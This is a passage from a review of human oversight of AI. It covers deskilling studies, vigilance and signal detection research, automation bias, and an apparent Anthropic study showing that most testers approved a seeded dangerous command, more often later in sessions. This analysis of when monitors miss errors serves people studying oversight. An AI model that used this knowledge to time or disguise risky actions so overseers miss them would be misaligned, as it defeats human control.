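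With AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, higher than on the "off" days but no better than the doctors' 28.4% before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already lowered the unaided results used for comparison. But a heavier schedule could produce the same pattern if it lowered detection on all days and AI made up part of the loss.

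Randomly choosing "on" and "off" days does not isolate the effect of exposure, because every doctor was exposed to the program. To do that, researchers would have to give AI to some doctors and withhold it from others during the same months, then compare how both groups perform without it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials.

### Later studies found no lasting loss

A Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Before the trial, six of the doctors had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori worked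 on both this trial and the Polish study.

| Doctors | Without AI, before exposure | Without AI, after exposure | Was AI still in use on other days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | Yes |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | No |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | No |

Neither change in Norway was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with a change from 28.3% to anywhere between about 23% and 31%. The trial therefore makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but does not rule out a smaller one. The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret because some performed only a few colonoscopies in the last phase, and all had more experience by then, which could have hidden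 a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. This would be reassuring about doctors' long-term skills but less so about oversight, because a doctor who has to take over when a program crashes in the middle of a working week is still used to its help, like the Polish doctors.

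A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), describes three years of follow-up at a single centre and more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who already found many adenomas got better even without AI, and those who found few neither improved nor declined. The editorial calls this the first robust evidence against deskilling, but that is too strong because the study had no group of doctors who never used AI, three years of ordinary experience could have offset a loss of skill, and the team included developers of the AI program.

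In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) calls evidence "demonstrated" if it comes from a suitable randomised or prospective study, and a "signal" if it comes from a single study or a design open to other explanations. Sánchez classes the evidence for loss of skill as a signal because it comes from one before-and-after study. This classification is fair, since the colonoscopy studies justify testing people's unaided performance but do not show that AI is steadily reducing the supply of experts.

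### Do beginners still get the practice?

If AI takes over the routine work that beginner doctors learn from, the supply of experts could shrink even if experienced doctors lose none of their skill.

Early results for finding polyps are mildly encouraging. The less experienced Norwegian doctors raised their detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, and their later unaided results showed no sign of harm. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of six doctors, some of whom had trained with AI. The AI-trained doctors later scored better on measures of colonoscopy quality. But the study was small and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between the doctors or their teachers could easily explain the result.

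These findings may not carry over to other work. A trainee in colonoscopy still steers the camera, examines the bowel and sees at once what the program has marked, so the program can act as a kind of tutor. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, consider a trainee planning treatment for a complex fracture. Traditionally, the trainee would interpret the images, propose a plan and defend it to a senior surgeon. If an AI system classifies the fracture and recommends how to fix it, the trainee may learn to check plans without learning to make them.

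An experienced surgeon can compare an AI's recommendation with years of cases, but a beginner may have nothing to compare it with. Vaishya and Vaish propose that trainees regularly write their own plan before they see the AI's, and that exams include cases without AI. Their editorial did not test whether trainees who learn with AI become worse surgeons. Such a test would take years because researchers would have to follow the trainees until they worked independently.

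The World Economic Forum article raises the same concern about a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. Such a lawyer might not notice that a clause is missing. Drafting experience should matter most for catching omissions, since there is nothing on the page to check.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi go further than Bainbridge. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities needed to do it.

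They argue that an agent produces plans, actions and text faster than its user can follow, while the user is also trying to get a job done. Most requests for approval are routine, so the user starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is right because it passes its tests. In their account, the user then gets less practice at looking for evidence and working through problems, and becomes worse at both. Errors become harder to notice, which makes the shortcuts more tempting.

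Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, simplified plans, which are harder to scrutinise. An overseer's weakness would then affect the next version of the system as well as that person's own decisions.

Some parts of this argument have much better support than others. Researchers have observed the shortcuts among experienced developers who supervise coding agents. The claim that people's abilities decline over time rests on weaker evidence, including developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code and a study that measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Most of this evidence concerns people who used AI to do a task. A more direct test would follow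 assigned overseers for months and test them without AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present the feedback loop as a hypothesis, in a position paper that reports no new experiment.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These points explain why adaptation may be difficult, but they do not show that it will fail, and the Norwegian doctors seem to have kept their skills through a period of AI use.

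The evidence better supports a more modest version of the thesis, that people who stop practising a task, or stop thinking hard about it, may become worse at supervising it. This loss comes from how an organisation arranges work, so the organisation can reduce it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi accept this, since they recommend rotation and regular practice without AI.

### Ways around the shortage

People with different skills can oversee an AI system together, so no one person needs them all. For example, a radiologist, a data scientist and a lawyer could share the work. Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often has to be shared like this. They tested their template for planning oversight on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that completing it well required people with different expertise. The exercise clarified who was responsible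 for what, but they did not measure whether the resulting teams prevented more harm.

A team also needs at least one member who understands the others' work well enough to ask the right person the right question. In the March example, the radiologist has to realise that the extra flags are worth mentioning to the data scientist. Using a team does not reduce the shortage of specialists, because the team still needs a radiologist.

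Central hubs could let organisations share scarce specialists. If ten hospitals each need a safety officer for half a day a week, none can justify a full-time post, but together they need one full-time officer. Pooling also reduces the idle time that small groups of reviewers need to keep queues short. The evidence for hubs is indirect. British hospitals already pay outside providers to meet excess demand in radiology, which shows that they can send work elsewhere. But the cost of outsourcing is rising, and a hub that hires from the same pool of radiologists moves the shortage without reducing it. Hub staff may also know less about each hospital's scanners and patients.

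Organisations could instead define narrower roles that need less training, such as checking one type of output for one type of error. The Norwegian trial offers some support from one narrow task, finding polyps. In every phase, the less experienced doctors found them in a larger share of patients than the experienced doctors did. They may have examined the bowel more carefully, but they may also have overestimated the size of the polyps, and the two groups saw different patients. Finding polyps also differs from finding a program's mistakes. A narrowly trained reviewer may catch the errors on a checklist but miss errors that nobody has listed, and could not take over if the system failed.

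AI can also relieve the shortage of specialists directly. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, in which AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. That saving would give radiologists plenty of time for oversight, unless hospitals used all of it to clear their backlogs. But each radiologist would also read fewer scans, leading to the loss of practice that concerned Bainbridge.

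The remaining option is training, either to produce more specialists or to teach AI literacy. Training more specialists is slow but addresses the shortage directly. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that training 10% more radiologists a year, along with ten more consultant oncologists, could save the National Health Service up to £120 million. AI literacy courses are much quicker, but their effect on oversight is doubtful. In one trial that Sánchez reviewed, doctors who had received such training still followed wrong advice from a language model. Completing a course is therefore weak evidence that an overseer can do the job. Employers would learn more by testing overseers on cases with known errors and periodically checking how well they do the underlying work without AI.

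## How does attention change during long monitoring for rare errors?

A fully skilled overseer can still miss an error, because attention changes over a long watch and people search differently when there is rarely anything to find. Research on how attention changes during a watch began in the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why trained radar operators in British aircraft kept failing to notice German submarines.

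### Mackworth's clock

The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the radar operator's job and published his results in 1948. Participants watched a pointer move around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, in equal steps, one per second. They had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or in 1% of its moves. The longest watch lasted two hours.

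After the first half hour, participants missed many more skips, and they did not recover during the rest of the watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies, puts the early drop at about 10%, followed by a slower decline. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals over time the vigilance decrement. They have since found it in many other tasks, and at least half of the loss usually comes within 15 minutes. The size of the loss varies. In results from three laboratories reproduced in *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

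Mackworth also looked for ways to stop the decline. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely, and telling participants how well they were doing reduced or removed the loss. Some participants had to listen for a telephone message while they watched. When it came after an hour, encouraging them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. Mackworth gave others a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone and warned them to be on high alert when it did, but this had no effect.

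Klein and Feltmate conclude that interruptions helped and that urging people to be attentive did not. The experiment does not fully separate the two effects, because the telephone call both interrupted participants and urged them on. It does suggest that telling reviewers in advance to stay alert will help little by itself.

### Three ways to miss more errors

A falling hit rate can have several causes, and signal detection theory gives a way to tell them apart. Each output gives the reviewer some evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give more of this evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, so some correct outputs look worse than some wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the reviewer needs before flagging an output, counted from the midpoint between the averages. If the evidence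 in both groups follows a bell curve of the same width, then:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A criterion of zero favours neither answer, and a higher one means the reviewer is more reluctant to flag an output. The reviewer in the first section, who caught 80% of errors and wrongly flagged 5% of correct outputs, has a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 0.4.

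The table uses these formulas for an invented reviewer whose hit rate falls from 84% to 69% during a shift.

| What happens during the shift | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift (d′ = 2, c = 0) | 84% | 16% | |
| Sensitivity falls (d′ = 1, c = 0) | 69% | 31% | Rest, a slower pace or a clearer display |
| Criterion becomes stricter (d′ = 2, c = 0.5) | 69% | 7% | A reason to expect errors, or to fear missing them |
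| Reviewer stops looking at 18% of cases | 69% | 13% | An interruption, or work that cannot continue without a response |

A manager who sees only the hit rate cannot tell these situations apart and may choose the wrong remedy. More rest does little for a reviewer who sees the evidence clearly but has decided that it is probably nothing, while a reviewer whose attention has drifted gains little from a sterner warning about missed errors.

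### The dispute over the cause

All three explanations for the decline in detection were in print by 1963. According to Klein and Feltmate's history, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found lower sensitivity to signals in a version of the clock task, and Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett suggested that observers sometimes stop attending to the display.

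Opinion has shifted more than once since then. A 1977 review of several dozen experiments found that observers consistently adopted a stricter criterion, while a fall in sensitivity was fairly unusual. Raja Parasuraman then narrowed the conditions for such a fall to tasks in which the items to be checked, few of which were signals, followed one another quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. But in 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority.

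Part of that loss may be a measurement artefact. People on watch often raise almost no false alarms. If they become stricter about what they report, their hit rate falls, but their false-alarm rate has little room to fall. Sensitivity calculated from these two rates then drops even though actual sensitivity has not changed. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) regard this as a major limitation of vigilance research.

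In 2016 David Thomson and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. Some participants also saw occasional words for other animals, which they more often mistook for targets. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these lures, participants' criterion for reporting a target still became stricter over time, but the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared.

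*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) used a different method that estimates lapses separately. It compared the first and last parts of a watch for 99 young adults and found evidence of all three causes. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) reports that later studies with the same approach confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses. These two causes therefore have the firmest support. Klein and Feltmate still think lost sensitivity should not be dismissed altogether, and it is reasonable to expect it under Parasuraman's conditions, a fast stream and a remembered standard.

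### Long sessions in real screening

Almost all of this research took place in laboratories, where a missed signal harms nobody. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database but only four that examined it in real work. It added another, covering mammograms (breast X-rays) from more than a million women in England, read by 360 experts who chose their own pace and breaks.

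The researchers followed readers through runs of up to 200 women's cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which is over two hours of work for most readers. They found no significant fall in the share of women in whom readers detected cancer. From the start to the end of such a run, the time readers spent on each woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, so they raised fewer false alarms. The order of the cases does not explain the fall in recalls, because in one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two experts read each batch in opposite orders and both recalled fewer women as they went on.

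This is good evidence that detection does not collapse after half an hour, but a modest decline remains possible. For every five additional women whose images were read, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over 200 women, that interval runs from a fall in the odds of about a fifth to a rise of about 3%.

A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, did find a small decline. Over the first 100 cases in a session, cancer detections fell by 5% and false alarms by 19%. Time on task may not be the cause, because radiologists might have put difficult cases aside for later. But the two studies are compatible, and both are consistent with readers applying a stricter criterion for recall as the session goes on. Readers would then stop recalling women with the faintest signs. Few of these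 women have cancer, so readers would avoid many false alarms and miss few or no extra cancers.

The mammogram readers also had advantages that Mackworth's participants lacked. Each image stayed on the screen until they had decided, and they could stop when they wanted. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, performance declined only when the workload was high. European aviation rules nevertheless require a break from baggage screening every 20 to 30 minutes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue against applying such limits to breast screening and would let experts choose how long their sessions last.

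### Why a fresh observer misses rare errors

One explanation for the stricter criterion is that people begin a watch expecting more signals than there are. As they learn how rare the signals are, they become less willing to report one. In 1978 the psychologist Angus Craig re-examined 30 published studies and found strong support for this explanation. It implies that someone who already knows how rare errors are could be reluctant to report them from the first minute, before becoming tired.

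Signal detection theory shows how strict. Suppose a reviewer wants to make as many correct judgments as possible, and let p be the base rate of errors. If an output shows an amount of evidence x, counted from the midpoint, then a wrong output is e^(x·d′) times as likely as a correct one to look like that. But correct outputs are (1 − p)/p times as common. Flagging is the better bet only when the first number is larger than the second, so the best criterion is the point where they are equal:

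c = ln((1 − p)/p) ÷ d′

The table shows the result for a reviewer with a d′ of 2, who can tell right from wrong fairly well.

| Base rate | Best criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer's eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same in every row. Of the insurer's 10,000 decisions a day, 100 are wrong. At the strict criterion, the reviewers catch about 10 of these errors and wrongly flag about 5 correct decisions, so they misjudge about 95 cases. At a criterion of zero, they would catch about 84 errors but wrongly flag about 1,570 correct decisions. If the insurer scores its reviewers by the share of judgments they get right, the strict criterion looks far better, even though reviewers using it miss about nine in ten errors.

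That result depends on treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is k times as bad, the best criterion becomes:

c = ln((1 − p)/(k·p)) ÷ d′

With k at 10, the reviewers should catch 44% of the errors and raise about 160 false alarms a day. With k at 99, the seriousness of a miss offsets the rarity of errors, so the criterion returns to zero and the hit rate to 84%. A still higher k would justify flagging outputs that look slightly more right than wrong. Whether a low hit rate is a failure therefore depends on how serious a missed error is, and reviewers can take that into account only if somebody tells them.

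Even then, people may adjust less than they should under the formula. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that paying people more for finding rare targets helped them find those targets, but how often a target appeared still affected their search more than the reward did.

### Rare targets in the laboratory and the clinic

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which reducing the share of displays with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. Unlike Mackworth's pointer, displays in this type of experiment usually stay in view until the observer answers, so people miss targets they had time to find.

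*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people set a much stricter criterion, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The formula predicts this pattern. The average probably overstates the effect, since larger studies tended to find smaller shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the results that met their criteria.

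A stricter criterion may not be the only reason people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to look for a T among L shapes, with a target in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. Mind wandering could explain most of the extra misses at low prevalence. The researchers observed mind wandering but did not control it, so they cannot be sure that it caused the misses, and they expect that rarity also has some direct effect. Habit may also contribute. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people in some circumstances get so used to answering "absent" that they do it too quickly. A reviewer who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day could easily do the same.

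*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the strongest test with professionals. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital, which raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

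The comparison is imperfect because the settings differed in more than the base rate. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient was waiting. The false alarm rate was also lower in the clinic (20% compared with 27%), though chance could explain that difference. Putting these rates into the formulas gives a stricter criterion in the clinic (0.2 compared with −0.3) but also a lower d′ (1.4 compared with 1.8). A stricter criterion therefore doesn't explain all of the difference in detection, and lapses or interruptions in a busy clinic may have contributed.

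The radiologists were much less strict than a reader who wanted only to maximise correct judgments. With a d′ of 1.4 and a base rate of 1%, such a reader would find fewer than one cancer in a hundred. The radiologists found 70%, roughly the optimal rate under the formula if a missed cancer is 80 times as bad as a needless recall. Professional norms can evidently offset much, though not all, of the effect of rarity.

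Other studies found smaller effects. In laboratory work by David Gur and colleagues, how common disease was did not change how well radiologists distinguished diseased cases from healthy ones overall, although a later analysis of the radiologists' confidence ratings was consistent with a shift in their criterion for calling a case diseased. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells in which rarity made people stricter only when they were told after each answer whether it was right.

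In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, immediate feedback was also associated with a larger effect. This seems to conflict with Mackworth's finding that feedback helps. One possible explanation is that feedback keeps people engaged during a dull watch, but in a search for rare targets it mostly confirms that there was nothing to find.

### Does this apply to people who review AI output?

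Mackworth's results apply most directly to a human on the loop who watches a live feed, such as the operator of a fleet of autonomous vehicles or an engineer following an agent's actions as they scroll past. In both cases the sign of trouble may be brief, and the system sets the pace. Lifeguards do a similar job, and Sharpe and Tyndall point out in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that studies found lifeguards' detection of drowning fell within 10 minutes. They argue that perfect vigilance is impossible. This is a good reason not to design a system that depends on it, but imperfect oversight can still reduce harm.

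When reviewers open contracts, code changes or scans from a queue, any error stays visible and they can look at it again. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals remain visible, and the results of the English mammogram study are broadly consistent with this. There is little support for a fixed 30-minute limit on this kind of work.

But steady performance can still be poor. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours. Their detection hardly declined, but they missed many signals throughout. An organisation that compares its reviewers' first and last hours might find no difference and wrongly conclude that they are catching most errors.

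The low-prevalence effect is more likely to carry over to reviewing AI output, because it appears in self-paced work and among experts, and because the arithmetic behind it applies to any judgment under uncertainty. Its size is harder to predict. Reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, which should weaken the effect, though Dewis and colleagues found it without giving feedback.

The type of judgment also matters. Caruso and colleagues note that when people sort borderline items into categories without feedback, they can become more lenient about what they put in the rarer category. Someone who checks AI-written letters for an unfair tone might therefore flag milder and milder cases as the letters improve. By contrast, someone looking for a wrong account number has a definite target and is more likely to miss it.

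These experiments used pointers, letters, luggage and medical images, so they do not establish how long a person can read AI-written code before accuracy falls, or what share of errors a reviewer of contracts would catch at a base rate of 1%. Users of coding agents block fewer commands as a long session goes on, but either fatigue or growing trust could explain this. An organisation that needs these figures must measure them on its own work. Because of the low-prevalence effect, an exam in which half the cases contain errors would overstate what reviewers catch on an ordinary day. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert known cases into the normal workload, which would in effect measure performance with seeded errors.

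The effect also changes the earlier calculations about growth. If the insurer's volume rises fivefold while its error rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, it still makes 100 wrong decisions a day. But a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who tries to make as many correct judgments as possible would now catch about 2% of them instead of 10%. Reviewers catch a larger share of the errors in the cases they see if they are sent only the doubtful ones. If one in ten of those cases is wrong, the same reviewer would catch 46% of the errors among them, but none of the errors in the cases the system was confident about.

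## Why do people approve wrong outputs that are in front of them?

People approve dangerous commands from coding agents even when the agent stops, displays the command and waits for their answer. Such a permission prompt should be hard to overlook, because the command doesn't scroll out of sight as it might in a live feed.

People who approve a wrong output may not have examined it, or they may have examined it and trusted the AI system too much. Suppose two radiologists each sign off a head scan on which an AI program missed a bleed. One was thinking about the next patient and never looked at that part of the image. The other saw a faint bright patch but decided it was nothing because the program had not marked it. A shorter queue might help the distracted radiologist, but the trusting one needs a better idea of what the program tends to miss.

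### Automation bias and complacency

The trusting radiologist shows automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) calls them commission and omission. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, for example by treating a harmless calcium deposit as a bleed because the program marked it. In an omission error, a clinician fails to act because the program gave no prompt, as with the missed bleed.

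Complacency, a related problem, means monitoring a system less closely because it has seemed dependable. It affects how often people look, whereas automation bias affects what they conclude. Either can cause an omission error.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or low level, or switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied.

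When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. Boredom is therefore a poor explanation, since monitoring alone should be duller than monitoring while flying. People with other work to do seem to have learned how little attention they could give the automation, and when its reliability stayed constant, they had no reason to reconsider. Most people who review AI output also have other work to do, such as finishing the software an AI agent is helping to write.

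### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many similar requests start approving them without examining them.

However, Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which even a careful reviewer would nearly always approve. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous.

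| Reviewer | Dangerous requests rejected | Safe requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Careful but cautious | 9 | 291 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random without reading | 0.3 on average | 299.7 on average | 97% |

The cautious reviewer stops nearly every dangerous request and the random reviewer stops almost none, yet they have the same approval rate. The reviewer who makes no mistakes has the highest rate. A rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could therefore mean that users had become careless or that the agent was making fewer bad requests. Users also reject safe commands when they want the agent to try something else.

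Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. These users chose to stop reviewing, which is different from failing to notice something. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do not accept everything they are shown.

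An organisation can check how careful its reviewers are by planting known errors and measuring what share they catch. It cannot calculate their hit rate from ordinary use, because dangerous requests that nobody noticed are never counted.

A few seeded errors are enough to reveal a large difference between reviewers. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors has about a 99% chance of catching at least seven of ten seeded ones, while someone who rejects 3% of requests at random would almost never do so. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 70% would take more than a hundred seeded errors.

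### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's 2026 study used a seeded error of this kind. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

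Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Careful reviewing cannot explain this result, because a careful reviewer would approve the routine prompts but not the dangerous one. The danger was also possible to recognise, since an automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this drop, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

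Fatigue also explains few of the misses. If testers had kept blocking 17% of dangerous commands throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143 and still missed about 874. Most testers must have been approving prompts without checking them effectively almost from the beginning. They may have brought the habit from their own work or assumed that the prompts were a formality.

It is harder to tell whether the testers failed to read the command or read it and thought it was safe. Signal detection theory could help, but it requires the false-alarm rate, here the share of safe commands the testers rejected, which Anthropic did not publish. If they rejected 3%, like ordinary users, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, well below the 1.4 of the Boston radiologists who read mammograms in the clinic. Such a low value for a clearly dangerous command would suggest that most testers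 did not read it. If they rejected only 0.1%, d′ would be about 2, and a strict criterion for rejecting commands would be a more plausible explanation.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results to explain why it was making automated approval the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and they had no product to ship. The study is strong evidence that people can approve an obvious danger, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of what experienced engineers catch in their own systems.

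Anthropic treats careful human review as possible. In its earlier post, it wrote that automated approval was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action. It still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers depend on.

### Programmers who checked and still missed the defect

Inattention isn't the whole problem, because people who check an output can still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people with at least basic Python skills as each completed six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote a function. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a visible defect, which made the supplied checks fail and came with a comment that identified the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement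 but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did before each failure.

| What the participant did | Failures |
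|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent had to write code that added up a customer's charges and subtracted refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily have revealed the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. To design that test, a reviewer has to consider that the agent might have mishandled refunds.

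Inattention alone could explain the six failures in which participants made no check of their own. In the 23 failures after general checks, participants seem to have placed too much trust in both the checks and the agent. One participant reported assuming that the solution was correct when the tests and the supplied checks both passed. Others asked the agent to check its own code. In the remaining 14 failures, participants tested for specific problems and still did not succeed, which suggests that they lacked skill or knowledge and that reminding them to pay attention would not have helped much.

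The results by skill level support this reading. The six beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An employer choosing reviewers for AI-written code should therefore look for programming skill and not assume that frequent users of agents are better at catching the agents' mistakes. Confidence is also a poor guide, because the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

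Visible failures seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may have restored their trust, much as a steady routine did for the people in the flight simulator. But the 11 results came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. Over the whole study, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after they had seen a visible one.

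Learning about their own mistakes may have helped participants more. After the first three tasks, they found out which of their solutions had failed. They had fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in those tasks, and they fixed 18 of 35 in the next three. They made additional checks about as often as before, but chose them better and interpreted the results more accurately. Practice could explain some of this improvement. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

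The study is small, and its overall success rate depends on which defects Dissanayake and colleagues chose. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. A third of the tasks had silent defects, far more than most reviewers encounter, so the low-prevalence effect could make real hit rates lower. However, the lack of real consequences may have lowered hit rates in the study. One participant reported making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

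### Doctors given faulty advice

Unlike a programmer, who can run code to see whether it works, a doctor often has to judge a diagnosis before any test can confirm it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received accurate recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

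NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that doctors given accurate advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first choice was correct in 90.5% of cases with accurate advice and 76.1% with faulty advice. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT.

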